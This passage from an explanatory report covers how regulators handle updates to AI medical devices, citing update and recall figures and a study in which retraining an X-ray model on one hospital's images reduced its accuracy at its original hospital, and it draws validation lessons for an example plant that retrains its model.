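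González and colleagues criticize both systems for requiring makers to monitor performance without defining what counts as a deterioration. They want makers to define this before approval, including what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. The written plan for the example plant should likewise say what happens when an update is better in storms and worse in calm weather, or the reverse.

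Regulators continued to work on this in 2026. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt change control plans. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

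### What happens to approved devices

AI medical devices have so far changed much more slowly than a model that a plant retrains every month. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined FDA documents for 416 AI devices up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of them at least once, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. Most of these updates added functions, and makers reported retraining the model on new data for only six devices. The figures may not include changes that needed no new application, and they mostly predate change control plans.

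There is little evidence on how performance changes after approval. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 authorized devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These figures suggest that some problems appear only in use, but they don't show how many recalls followed an update.

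Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays from one of three hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 images from another. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. After retraining, this chance rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points at the new hospital and fell by an average of 17.6 at the original one. The worst case was a model from a Boston hospital, which gained 7 points on images from a hospital in Maryland and lost 27 on images from its own hospital.

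A test that used only the newest data would have approved that update. The example plant could make the same mistake by retraining after a dry year and testing the new model only on recent weather. The plant should also replay every version through the same stored storms, even though those storms become a weaker test each time the engineers see the results.
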